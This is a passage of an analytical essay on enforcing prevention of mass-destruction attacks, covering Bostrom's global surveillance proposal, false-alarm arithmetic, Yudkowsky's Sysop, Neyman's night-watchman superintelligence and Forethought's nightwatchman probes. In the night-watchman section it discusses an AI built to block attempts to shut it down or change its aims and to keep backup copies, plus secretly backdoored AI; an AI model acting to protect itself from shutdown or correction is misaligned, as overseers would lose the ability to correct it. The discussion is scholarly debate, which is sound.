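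Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not forecast the $140 price, but he thinks falling prices for cameras, storage and computing could soon make the system affordable. He says that at $140 per person it would probably save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes and much of the spending on police, courts and prisons.

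That last benefit should worry anyone who wants the system to have a limited remit. A system that pays for itself by catching burglars would watch for more than weapons of mass destruction, and its operators would have a financial reason to keep adding offences for it to detect.

The cost also depends on how often the software alerts an officer. Suppose it did so once a year for each wearer, each review took five minutes, and each officer worked 1,800 hours a year. Then 8 billion wearers would require about 370,000 officers. If the software alerted an officer once a day for each wearer, they would require about 135 million.

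### What Bostrom does and does not endorse

Critics sometimes treat the freedom tag as a policy proposal. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that Bostrom is often misread, and says Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only if someone discovers a biological technology with which a single attacker could kill billions. The commenter is right that Bostrom's claim is conditional but states the condition too narrowly, because Bostrom also says that any general ability to cope with cheap mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

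He regards his argument as one reason for stronger surveillance, and its weight depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. He does not say whether, on balance, the world should build the panopticon. His argument supports only the capacity to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly condemns, not the use of the same cameras to enforce a disputed law on drugs or blasphemy.

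He comes closer to a recommendation on timing. A surveillance network takes years to build, but a blogger might explain tomorrow how anyone could use last week's laboratory result to cause mass destruction. He therefore considers building the network in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits this would create a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which somebody could turn on for other purposes.

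### Looking for 800 people among 8 billion

A system that watches everyone to find a very rare kind of person has a problem with false alarms, even if its software is excellent. Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder. That is one in ten million, a tenth of the proportion Bostrom thinks plausible. Suppose also that the software flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everybody else. The table compares this with using the same software on 100,000 people who have a piece of equipment the weapon requires, ten of whom are plotters. All the figures are illustrative.

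| | Everyone | Holders of essential equipment |
|---|---|---|
| People watched | 8 billion | 100,000 |
| Plotters among them | 800 | 10 |
| Plotters flagged | 792 | About 10 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 8 million | About 100 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a plotter | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 11 |

Police could carefully interview 110 people but not 8 million, and if they arrested all 8 million, nearly every prisoner would be innocent.

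Anybody who wants to use the weapon has to get the equipment, so plotters are a thousand times more common among equipment holders, and an alarm about a holder is more likely to be right. Watching a smaller group in which plotters were no more common would reduce the number of false alarms but wouldn't make each alarm more informative. The calculation also assumes that the remaining 790 plotters can do nothing without the equipment. In the world of glass-and-battery bombs, everyone is a holder, so the right-hand column doesn't apply.

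The table assumes the software judges each person once, but the freedom tag would judge people continuously. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of people every day, about 31% of the population would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year.

Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The software in the example flags about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter, so it would have to cut its false alarms to one person in 100,000 to reach that ratio. He also mentions milder responses to weak suspicion, such as keeping suspects away from the necessary equipment, or making only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. These would harm innocent people less than prison would, but almost everyone on the list would still be innocent.

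The plotters whom the software misses may matter even more. In the example it misses eight, and if each has a virus that can kill billions, catching the other 792 achieves very little. On the earlier assumption that a disaster could require anything from one to 10,000 attackers, stopping 99% of 10,000 attackers would prevent disaster in about half of the cases. This is much better than the 7.5% from halving their number, but disaster would still happen in the other half.

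### How much a more capable AI would help

A dominant AI would presumably make fewer mistakes than the software in the example, and it could follow up its own suspicions. If it checked everyone flagged a second time with the same accuracy, and the errors in the two checks were unrelated, about 8,000 innocent people and 784 plotters would remain, so about one in 11 people still flagged would be a plotter. A third check would leave about eight innocent people and 776 plotters. The AI could do all this without telling a human officer anything, so most false alarms would never lead to disclosure or a visit from officers.

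This result depends mostly on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. A vaccine researcher who looks suspicious because she grows dangerous viruses will look just as suspicious if the AI examines the same behaviour again. Later checks help only if they use different evidence, such as a test of what is in her flask. Each check also lets a few more plotters go, and by the third the AI has missed 24 of the original 800. It could avoid this by continuing to observe people it is unsure about, but then it would have to watch them more closely and for longer.

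Greater intelligence also can't help an AI tell a plotter from an innocent person on video if the plotter has so far done nothing that an innocent person wouldn't do. Recognising someone assembling a weapon is therefore much easier than predicting who will decide to assemble one next year.

Police experience with simpler software is some reason to be cautious about prediction. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), forces in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago shelved certain predictive policing systems after critics objected that they relied on biased records and produced self-fulfilling prophecies. A smaller group of critics considers the whole method pseudoscientific. Participants in the discussions described in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) did not object in principle to software that predicts where crime will occur.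 Of the uses they considered, they objected most to risk assessments of individuals. A superintelligence might avoid the bias and the crude statistics, but it would still be assessing individuals, and some people would object to that even if its predictions were accurate.

The AI's accuracy would also be hard to measure. Its makers could measure false alarms by running it on people they knew to be harmless. But to measure how many plotters it missed, they would need examples of plotters, and there are very few. They could stage fake plots, but real ones might look different, especially if the plotters knew what the AI was looking for.

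### Who controls the cameras

The most familiar objection to universal surveillance is that whoever runs it will abuse it. Bostrom accepts that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI sharply cuts the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and how surveillance feeds predictive policing that represses opponents before they act. The saving in labour matters politically because a secret police force that needs thousands of informers has to keep them loyal, and they may talk or refuse. Software that monitors every video feed removes the need for most of them.

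Democratic government is only a partial safeguard. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the surveillance scholar Steven Feldstein, who found that even democracies with robust oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. Voters can replace those governments, so it would be surprising if oversight worked better for a system that nobody could overpower.

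Bostrom's main answer is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for the decision, with names and other details removed. He thinks cryptography and careful design might make a system effective at its official task and "somewhat resistant" to other uses, but he leaves open how likely this is in practice. Such a design would prevent one rogue official from searching the archive for a former wife, but it would do less against a government that appointed all the supposedly independent parties.

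Goertzel considers a more specific form of abuse, in which the Nanny's developers secretly make it obey only them. He argues that they might be too afraid to try, because anyone who suspected it might torture them for the password. He also proposes an open, international and democratic development process, which is more persuasive because outsiders could then inspect the code. He answers the worry that the Nanny itself might become a tyrant by saying that "power corrupts" is a truth about human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue fixed goals has no reason to become greedy. Even if he is right about the AI, his argument doesn't apply to the people who choose its goals.

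Abuse becomes far worse if nobody can end it. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology took over a world government, the result could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative. Today people can flee a surveillance state or learn from neighbouring countries that life can be different. A worldwide system would leave them nowhere to go, and it could detect a reform movement at its first meeting.

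He replies that building surveillance does not necessarily make totalitarianism more likely, because a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a cruder one that frightened governments would rush through after a disaster. This is possible, but the careful project would also give those governments a finished system to take over. Which effect is larger depends on whether the safeguards would survive a panic, and there is little evidence that they would. He also replies that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to avoid the destruction of civilisation. Many people would agree if they knew that a black ball was coming, but it is much harder to accept a permanent danger of tyranny to guard against a technology that may not exist.

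### Protection as an alternative to watching

Some critics doubt that the world is as vulnerable as the argument requires. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making something like easy nukes more likely, and warns of the dangers of relying too much on governance. The post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* questions whether technological development has to continue at all. Bostrom agrees that societies can give up particular lines of research, but his argument needs only one black ball, and somebody may draw it before anyone recognises the danger.

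Bostrom's urn metaphor may exaggerate how blindly people invent things. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. Bostrom himself suggests that the balls could have different textures, which would give people some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it. If such clues exist, researchers can avoid dangerous technologies and look for others that protect against them.

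He calls this policy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first or soon afterwards. His examples include air filters, stronger public health systems and better monitoring of disease outbreaks, and he advises people to think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines. Most of the protective measures involve little or no surveillance of individuals. An air filter removes a virus without identifying who released it, and health officials can test a city's sewage for a new disease without knowing who is infected.

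For the enforcer, a release that infects hardly anyone is as good as one it prevented. If 3 million people could make the virus, the enforcer would have to stop about 96.5% of attempts, under the earlier calculation's assumptions. Defences that contained 97% of releases would achieve this without anyone watching potential attackers. If all 8 billion people could make it, the same defences would still fail to contain about 240 releases, so someone would have to intercept nearly all of those too.

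This treats each release as independent of the others, which is probably too optimistic. Attackers can study the defences, and a virus that gets past the filters in one city will get past the same filters everywhere. Bostrom also points out that an adequate defence may be much harder to develop than the weapon. For example, nobody knows how to protect a city from a nuclear bomb that is already inside it. The alternative is strongest against pandemics, where protection only needs to stop enough infections for the outbreak to die out.

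## The Sysop, which makes harmful acts impossible

Air filters and disease monitoring limit the damage after an attack. A more ambitious protection would control matter itself to make attacks impossible. Yudkowsky and others debated such a scheme from 2000 to 2002 on the Extropians mailing list, which drew people who hoped technology would radically improve human life. They called it the Sysop, short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer.

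### An operating system for matter

Programs on an ordinary computer write to the disk through the operating system, which refuses requests to change another user's files. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a friendly superintelligence that would handle all the matter in the Solar System in much the same way. It would do whatever people asked unless the request broke its "citizenship rules". Nobody could use it to kill someone, take more than their share of the Solar System's resources, or move another person's mind into a computer against that person's will.

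He reached this idea by considering a future in which many superintelligences each ran a separate community with its own rules. Most might be good, but he compared the process to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. Sooner or later one would be an aggressor, and it would destroy everyone who lacked impregnable defences. If every community did have such defences, the ruler of one could torture trillions inside it and nobody outside could intervene. A Sysop underneath all the communities would prevent both disasters.

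Yudkowsky presented the Sysop as a prediction about what a friendly superintelligence would choose, and he did not want programmers to build it in. *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (Yudkowsky, 2001) adds that such an AI would abandon the arrangement if it failed and would never adopt it if it were unnecessary. The idea soon fell out of favour even with its supporters. In August 2001, Brian Atkins, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute, wrote that the institute had removed nearly all mention of the Sysop from its website (*Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, Atkins, 2001). Yudkowsky later proposed CEV instead.

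In another message in the *Sysop vs. Liberty* thread, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that the Sysop would require turning all the matter in the Solar System into "SysopMatter", although unmodified human bodies could probably do without it. Nobody knows how to make such a material. If it could be made, the Sysop would work even in Bostrom's world, where people can make bombs from glass, metal and a battery, because the Sysop would control all three.

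### A laser aimed at a house

This example expands on a brief description of a refusal in *Creating Friendly AI*. Suppose a man owns a few tonnes of matter and has quarrelled with his neighbour. He turns some of the matter into a telescope and some into a laser for cutting metal. The Sysop carries out both requests, and he need not notice that it exists. When he later tries to fire the laser at his neighbour's house, the controls return an "illegal operation" error and the laser doesn't fire. He can still use it to cut metal. The police don't visit him, no court fines him, and the neighbour may never hear about it.

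The God Machine would have changed the man's mind, whereas the Sysop would leave him as angry as before. Eugen Leitl, a persistent critic of the scheme, distinguished these two kinds of control in *Re: Post Singularity Earth* (2002). He wrote that an AI could impose a hard bound, so that you can't do something when you try, or a soft bound, so that you never feel inclined to poke out your neighbour's eye. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in the same thread that he meant only the hard bound, and called the soft one "pure evil and grossly unnecessary". People under a Sysop would therefore keep part of the freedom that Harris wanted to protect, because they could still decide to do something terrible and attempt it, though they could not succeed.

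To refuse the shot, the Sysop needs information about where the beam would go, whose house is in the way, and whether the owner has agreed, since she may have hired the man to demolish it. It could gather these facts at the laser, use them for a fraction of a second and delete them. It does not need to find out why he is angry or what he wrote in his diary. The Sysop would still be observing everyone who uses a laser, but it would disclose nothing and need not build a profile of anyone.

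Deleting the facts is safe only if refusals almost never fail. If the Sysop let through one shot in a thousand at random, a man who tried a thousand times would have a 63% chance of hitting the house. An enforcer with that failure rate would need to keep records of who had already tried.

Yudkowsky claimed that nobody would lose any freedom worth having under a Sysop, and he challenged the list to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but that it would forbid. Gordon Worley (2001), who started the *Sysop vs. Liberty* thread, objected to any AI having a veto over his nanobots. He would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage. Jim Fehlinger (2001) answered the challenge more directly by asking whether people could leave for a universe of their own, without the Sysop.

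Yudkowsky thought privacy would survive too. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001), he argued that the Sysop would have no interest in people's sexual habits, so their midnight meetings might as well take place outside the Solar System. He thought an AI's lack of any wish to interfere could protect people as reliably as a law of physics. But people would still depend on that lack of interest, as Pettit's slave depends on his master's kindness. Worley had suggested a version with no conscious mind in charge, in which the rules would hold as physical laws do. Yudkowsky found this less frightening but less plausible.

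### How much the Sysop has to know

In the *Sysops and enlightened despots* thread, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg (2001) argued that enlightened despots cannot exist because they would need accurate information about everybody's preferences. An AI despot would have to handle roughly as much information as the whole society processes. That would make it a large part of the society, and it would produce still more information to analyse. Whenever anything else became more complex, the AI would have to become more complex to stay ahead. Either growth would have to stop, or society would use most of its resources to monitor itself.

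In a reply the same day, Atkins said the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex single being it protected. It would evaluate each new thing once and then store a "recipe" for dealing with it. If it could also place copies of itself in different regions, he expected the cost to stay fairly stable, like the cost of electricity or government today.

Leitl made the strongest claim about the burden. He thought the Sysop would probably need one warden for each citizen, each considerably smarter than the smartest citizen, and would have to model the entire world because actions can have consequences years later. He guessed that this would use about 90% of available resources. Yudkowsky replied that the loss might not matter much. He thought that having 10^51 bytes of computer memory for a civilisation's citizens instead of 10^52 would feel more like a 2% loss than a 90% one.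 The 2% seems to come from comparing the exponents, 51 and 52, which makes sense only if each tenfold increase is worth about the same to people. A warden for every citizen would be complete surveillance regardless of the resources it used.

His better reply was that the Sysop doesn't need to predict so much. Harming people normally requires doing something to their bodies or property, so the AI can look for that and ignore the rest. In an earlier exchange with Leitl, *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Yudkowsky (2000) had said the Sysop would not try to create the best of all possible worlds. This answers Sandberg's comparison with a despot, because a ruler who decides what is best for everyone needs to know what everyone wants, whereas an AI that only blocks assaults needs to know whether the person affected consents.

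The Sysop needs far less computing if it checks only the operations that affect somebody else's property. Suppose people's computers and machines perform a million operations for every one that does, and the Sysop spends a thousand operations checking each of the ones that do. Its checks would then add only 0.1% to the total. If it had to inspect every operation, even spending just one operation on each, it would need as much computing as the whole society. So Atkins is right if the Sysop can check only the operations that affect other people's property, and Sandberg is right if it has to inspect them all.

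Yudkowsky's own rules require the second arrangement as well, which is a problem for Atkins. The Sysop is supposed to stop people from creating a conscious being on a home computer and tormenting it. That crime involves nobody else's property, and the victim does not exist until the criminal creates it. Justin Corwin asked on the list whether he could simulate some roughly human-level minds to study a point in game theory, if most of them would be hurt and he would erase them all afterwards. Yudkowsky answered that Corwin would have to keep the simulation too coarse to create anyone with a citizen's rights. To enforce this, the Sysop would have to examine what everybody's computers were doing and decide whether any of it amounted to a person, so its citizens' privacy depends heavily on which victims the rules protect.

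An engineered virus falls between the laser and the simulated mind. A biologist who grows the virus in his own laboratory affects no one else until he releases it and strangers inhale it along with thousands of harmless microbes. The Sysop could stop the virus in their lungs without knowing anything about the biologist, but it would have to monitor everyone's lungs. If it blocked the virus in his flask instead, it would need to know what the virus does to a human body, but it wouldn't have to monitor the public.

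The Sysop also couldn't be as simple as Atkins suggested, because even though each check may be simple, the system has to protect the checks from tampering. Fehlinger had pointed out in March that it would have to out-think any group of citizens who conspired against it, not just the cleverest citizen. In a later message in the *Earthweb* thread, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that an operating system for matter would have to be superintelligent, because people would easily break into a simpler one. Programmers could not even secure the sandboxes meant to contain Java programs. By 2002 he was describing the Sysop as the largest mind in its civilisation by several orders of magnitude.

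Sandberg also argued that no finite amount of computing can determine whether certain things are dangerous. Atkins asked for an example and said that the Sysop could simulate whatever it encountered. One example would be a bomb wired to detonate if a computer finds a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture. A simulation could run for a billion years without showing whether the bomb will ever go off. But the Sysop does not need to know, because it can let the computer search and block the detonation. Sandberg's argument still applies to dangers that the Sysop would not recognise even as they happened, or could not interrupt.

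The burden also grows if people want the Sysop to protect them from accidents. Atkins suggested on SL4, another mailing list, that the Sysop could warn people of dangers it couldn't prevent. Jeff Bone (2001) replied in *Re: Sysop yet again* that warning them early enough to escape would require detailed simulation.

### Cars that will not start

In a 2013 article on making crime impossible by design, the legal scholar Michael Rich discussed a more modest version of the same idea, using the example of cars that will not start for a drunk driver. Like the Sysop, such a car prevents the offence without arresting anyone, and to do so it has to measure something, such as the alcohol in the driver's breath. The measurement can take a few seconds and stay inside the car, which needs no record of it once the engine has started or been blocked. Reporting every failed test to the police would disclose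 the measurement without making the car any better at preventing drunk driving.

The driver can defeat a simple breath test by asking a sober friend to blow into the device. To prevent this, the car would have to check who was blowing, perhaps with a camera pointed at the driver's seat. Even if it deleted the pictures, it would be observing more than alcohol. How much a system must observe to block an act therefore depends partly on how hard people try to get around the system.

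Fairness requires observation too. Suppose a woman has had three glasses of wine when a wildfire reaches her street. A police officer might let her drive to safety, and a court might excuse her afterwards, but the car won't start. Its makers could add an exception for emergencies, but then the car would have to detect the fire. Enforcing a rule without exceptions requires very little information, and each exception adds to the amount needed.

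### The case against perfect enforcement

Many rules have exceptions that nobody wrote down. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which is about language models refusing to help people evade even unjust or absurd rules, gives several examples. The people who banned vehicles from a park may not have thought of a child's motorised wheelchair. A doctor may exceed the standard dose of a drug because a patient's rare genetic condition makes that dose useless. In both cases somebody breaks the letter of a rule while respecting its purpose. A machine that made rule-breaking impossible would have to understand each rule's purpose to avoid blocking these acts too.

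Kolt (2026) gives the current form of the wider argument in *Superintelligence and Law*. Officials have limited time and information, so they detect only some offences. AI agents working at superhuman speed could bring about "perfect enforcement", discovering and penalising even the most minor breach. Kolt warns that people would then be unable to resist unjust laws through civil disobedience, and might find it harder to reform a law because the authorities could punish them before they challenged it in court. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt wrote with Nicholas Caputo and others, also accepts that breaking the law is sometimes morally desirable.

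Kolt describes certain punishment, whereas a Sysop would prevent the offence. Prevention is kinder to the individual but in some ways worse for a protest movement. Protesters who expect punishment can still break an unjust law in public and use the trial to explain why. If the act is impossible, there is no trial, and the public never sees anyone willing to suffer for the cause. People also often learn that something forbidden is harmless because somebody does it anyway, and a Sysop would take away that chance.

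One answer is that law has always put some things beyond challenge. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) compares "legal by design" technology, which carries out rules in ways nobody can contest, with the norms that modern legal systems treat as incontestable. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a person can still disobey an incontestable law, which isn't possible when technology prevents the act, as with a car that won't start.

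A more convincing answer is that the AI could enforce only a short list of rules. Kolt's argument concerns the whole of the law, including minor offences. If an AI prevented only mass killing, people could still trespass, block roads, leak documents and refuse to pay their taxes. It is hard to think of a just protest or a reform that requires anyone to attempt mass killing.

Yudkowsky's list protects property as well as lives, so it is too long for this reply to work. In 1960 black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in a privately owned shop and refused to leave. A Sysop that let owners decide who could use their property might have prevented the sit-in by keeping the students out.

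Even a single rule can need exceptions. A ban on releasing engineered viruses would stop a doctor from releasing a harmless one that spread immunity to a deadly disease. The AI's makers could limit the ban to dangerous viruses, but then the AI would have to judge which ones are dangerous. Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty when Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, asked about manufacturing a conscious girlfriend who would dismantle herself after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having consented. Yudkowsky (2001) thought this was probably child abuse but wasn't sure. He concluded that what matters is how confidently people expect the Sysop to decide such cases correctly.

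A short list of banned acts can also grow, as it could under the freedom tag. If a government that controlled a Sysop added a ban on strikes, workers could not strike illegally to show how many of them opposed the ban.

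## The night-watchman AI, which stops only large-scale harm

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025), Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), proposes a superintelligence that would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and rival superintelligences but leave one-off murders to ordinary police. It would enforce far fewer rules than the Sysop, whose rules covered every theft and assault in the Solar System. Neyman took the name from Nozick's minimal state. After writing the essay, he learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022 under essentially the same name.

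Neyman promises "minimally intrusive surveillance" but spends only a few lines on it. He thinks the AI will easily see one country preparing to invade another. Bioterrorism is a little trickier, but he guesses that detecting it is "ultimately not that hard". He may be right about some of the AI's duties, but he gives it more duties than the phrase "keeping the peace" suggests.

### A treaty between rivals

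Neyman imagines the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, which people expect within a year or two. In this scenario, researchers have worked out how to make AI trustworthy, but if many people have access to powerful AI, small groups can still use it for bioterrorism. If one country controls the best systems, a rival that is falling behind might start a nuclear war to avoid being at that country's mercy. A treaty to build a single peacekeeping AI could end the race.

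The major powers would first agree on a written list of the AI's duties. They would then open the development process to one another, so that each could check that the developers had trained the AI on the agreed list and that the AI had no hidden backdoor. Neyman isn't sure that so much openness is realistic, but he thinks the powers might come to mostly trust the process.

He expects the AI to keep the peace largely by warning people. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell the Russian government that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the AI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

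Some powers might demand exceptions. China, for example, might refuse to sign unless the treaty let it invade Taiwan. Neyman would regret such a clause but might accept it. He is optimistic about compromise because the American states agreed on a constitution despite their disputes over representation and the slave trade. That example is less reassuring than he intends, because the compromise stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves until 1808 and the enslaved people had no say in it. An accepted moral policy needs the support of nearly everyone it affects, but the major powers could all accept a treaty that the people of Taiwan would reject.

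When the AI's duties are unclear, a court-like body made up of people, AIs, or people with AI advisers could interpret them. Alternatively, the AI could simulate a chosen panel of people and follow whatever they agreed on, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength. Changing the AI's duties or retiring it would probably require a consensus of the major powers. Neyman would not name the United States and China in this rule, because both might be unimportant in 100 years.

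He also sketches a variation in which several AIs divide the work, with one guarding against biological threats and another against unsafe AI. In another, the United States and China each build a night watchman, with the Chinese one overseeing America and its allies and the American one overseeing everybody else. Each government's AI would then learn its rival's military secrets, so the treaty would have to limit both what the AI could observe and what it could report to its own government.

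### What each duty requires the AI to see

An army that can conquer a country needs tanks, fuel and field hospitals, and satellites can photograph all of them. Commercial satellites photographed Russian forces gathering near Ukraine for months before the invasion of February 2022. The pictures could not show whether Russia meant to attack, and many well-informed people thought it was bluffing. A night-watchman AI that could disable the tanks when they crossed the border would not need to know Russia's intentions, and it would not have to act on the buildup.

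The AI would have less time to stop missiles and cyberattacks. An intercontinental missile arrives about half an hour after launch, and an attack on a power grid may involve no troop movements. The AI would have to monitor missile silos, submarines and military networks, which governments guard more closely than almost anything else. But it would be watching armed forces, and most private citizens would be unaffected.

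Neyman also wants the AI to prevent genocide, which is harder to separate from the murders he leaves to the police. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, often with machetes. An AI that acted within days of the first massacres could have saved most of the victims, using the kind of information that journalists and aid workers were already sending out. To prevent the first killings as well, it would have had to distinguish them from ordinary murders, so it would have needed to know about ordinary murders even though it would not prevent them.

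The word "minimally" is most doubtful for bioterrorism. From the street, a small biology laboratory may look like any other office, and there is no border at which to stop a virus. One commenter on Neyman's post mentions work on consensual inspections, in which biology labs reassure one another that none of their student volunteers is making something dangerous. Another replies that these inspections don't help much if the dangerous thing is cheap and easy to create.

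Inspections can also be less frequent when an attack takes longer to prepare. If an inspector visits a lab at random times, on average *r* times a year, the chance that no visit falls within a project lasting *T* years is e^(−*rT*). For a 99% chance of at least one visit in that time, *rT* has to be about 4.6. The table assumes that any visit during the project would expose it.

| Time needed to prepare the attack | Random visits needed per year |
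|---|---|
| One year | About 5 |
| One month | About 55 |
| One week | About 240 |
| One day | About 1,700 |

A lab could put up with five surprise visits a year, but 240 would mean having an inspector there almost every working day. If AI tools speed up biological research, inspections that are frequent enough today will become too rare. Inspectors also have to know that a lab exists, and a plotter working in a garage will not register it. To find the garage, the AI would have to track sales of DNA and equipment, or look inside buildings in general. Neyman's guess is therefore reasonable as long as making a virus takes months and requires specialist supplies, but it would fail if kitchen supplies were enough.

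Neyman considers rival superintelligences the biggest threat to the night-watchman AI's ability to keep the peace. The AI would either prevent the training runs that might produce them or audit the resulting systems, perhaps with extensive oversight of their training. The largest training runs currently need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI would also keep improving itself, and as it grew stronger it could safely allow more capable AIs. It might therefore have to watch only the few systems that came close to its own strength. However, a much weaker system might still help somebody design a virus, in which case the night-watchman would have to watch many more systems.

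The night-watchman AI must also prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through the agreed procedure. It needs cameras and guards around its computers. Detecting conspiracies requires far more surveillance, since a conspiracy can consist entirely of conversations. People plotting sabotage may also sound like people campaigning for the major powers to retire the AI lawfully. Its makers could let it defend its hardware but forbid it to investigate its critics. This would leave some risk of a surprise attack, which they could reduce by keeping backup copies of the AI in many places.

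The last of these duties is to prevent underhanded negotiation. Neyman gives the example of the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. The victim of such a threat knows about it and can complain. Without complaints, the AI would have to listen to all diplomatic talks to catch every threat, because somebody can make one in a single sentence in a closed room. An enforcer can rely on complaints instead of watching everyone when victims know about a wrong in time for someone to help them. This works for extortion and most invasions, but not for a virus, because the people it infects find out too late.

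### Tyrants, borders and the last resort

An AI that stops all invasions will also protect bad governments. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, for example, overthrew the Khmer Rouge in January 1979, after Khmer Rouge rule had killed well over a million Cambodians. A commenter on Neyman's post asks who could intervene if a state became brutally oppressive, or began murdering a regional minority that then tried to secede. Neyman's AI would stop a genocide itself, but his proposal is weaker against a government that jails and tortures its opponents without killing large numbers of people. He wants the AI to prevent "entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism", but a government can be cruel for decades without being permanently entrenched. Other countries could no longer remove such a government by force.

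If its makers added torture to the list, the AI would have to watch prisons and police stations worldwide. Many people would welcome that, since the AI would mainly observe officials, but governments that practise torture would be unlikely to sign the treaty. A rule that everyone may leave their country would be easier to enforce, because the AI could concentrate on the borders. Governments would have a reason to treat people better, although the rule would do nothing for those already in prison.

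The same commenter asks what the AI should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. This would be a very small invasion or ordinary law enforcement, depending on whether one regards Taiwan as part of China. The commenter doubts that anybody can describe international politics in simple rules without loopholes. The commenter is probably right, but courts routinely apply vague rules, and Neyman's interpreters could do the same. The vagueness increases the need for surveillance, because police officers on a ferry could pass for tourists, and the AI would have to know who they were and why they had come. If it ignored everything smaller than a full invasion, a government could take territory in many small steps.

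Another commenter compares the AI to the United States acting as world policeman, and asks why countries would need a superintelligence for this when they could already agree to use nuclear weapons against anyone who broke a rule. The commenter thinks an AI's main advantage might be that it would enforce rules impartially and not use its surveillance for other purposes. China would presumably rather have its submarines tracked by a neutral AI than by the US Navy, but only if it was convinced that the AI was neutral.

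The possibility of war also affects peaceful negotiations, because each side knows what might happen if the talks fail. A commenter on Neyman's post points out that if the AI bans war, whatever replaces it as the last resort becomes very important. On Earth, each country might keep what it has. But a country with a strong army and large territorial claims could expect more than that if war were still possible, so it might refuse to sign the treaty, or seize the territory before the treaty took effect. In space, almost nobody owns anything yet, so dividing it by current ownership wouldn't determine who gets what. The commenter thinks the benefits of peace might be large enough for a compromise, but reaching one could mean deciding at the outset many of the questions that Neyman hoped to leave for later.

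### Who would own the galaxies

Neyman's AI would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. He compares such claims to an imagined treaty of 1700 in which England gave up its parts of Canada in return for all of the Milky Way except Earth. It would have no legitimacy today, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. He leaves open how people should eventually divide space.

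A year later, in July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published a more detailed answer in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others wrote it (*AI 2040 Plan A thread*). A supplement on space governance discusses how to distribute the resources of other stars and galaxies.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* describes and criticises the part of the plan that would give people property rights in space. People could trade these rights for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. The planners also consider distributing the resources gradually, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The critic fears that the rich would buy up other people's galaxies. In post-Soviet Russia, ordinary people received shares in state companies, but most sold them cheaply, and within a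 decade a few owners controlled the companies.

This is a problem for any enforcer whose short list includes property. Revolutions and land reforms have sometimes ended very unequal ownership on Earth, but nobody can revolt successfully against owners whom a dominant AI protects. The critic would forbid people to sell their shares, even indirectly through thousand-year leases. The AI could enforce this without reading everyone's contracts, by refusing to recognise any transfer. Few buyers would then pay much for a galaxy, because the seller could take it back.

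To enforce property rights across enormous distances, the supplement also suggests in passing that every probe sent to settle another star system might carry a "nightwatchman ASI" to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. In August 2026 the research organisation Forethought developed this suggestion into a full proposal, *A nightwatchman on every probe*.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

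Forethought argues that punishment cannot keep order between galaxies. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, the neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each would prefer to let others commit the resources. An enforcer therefore has to be present before an attack happens.

Forethought worries about three kinds of harm. Colonists might waste vast resources racing to claim more of space. A civilisation might create suffering on an astronomical scale behind defences that no outsider could break. Or somebody might trigger a disaster such as false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light destroys every particle it reaches. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that the most advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately.

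Spreading out makes such disasters more likely. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Toby Ord's explanation that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century.

Under Forethought's plan, each nightwatchman would have overwhelming power within its own star system. It would monitor the growth of industry and the creation of other superintelligences, and would let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It or a trusted delegate would probably have to audit how people used computers and other resources. It could also enforce contracts between distant star systems if the parties asked, and it might collect taxes. Legitimate authorities could update its rules, for instance after a vote to add a prohibition.

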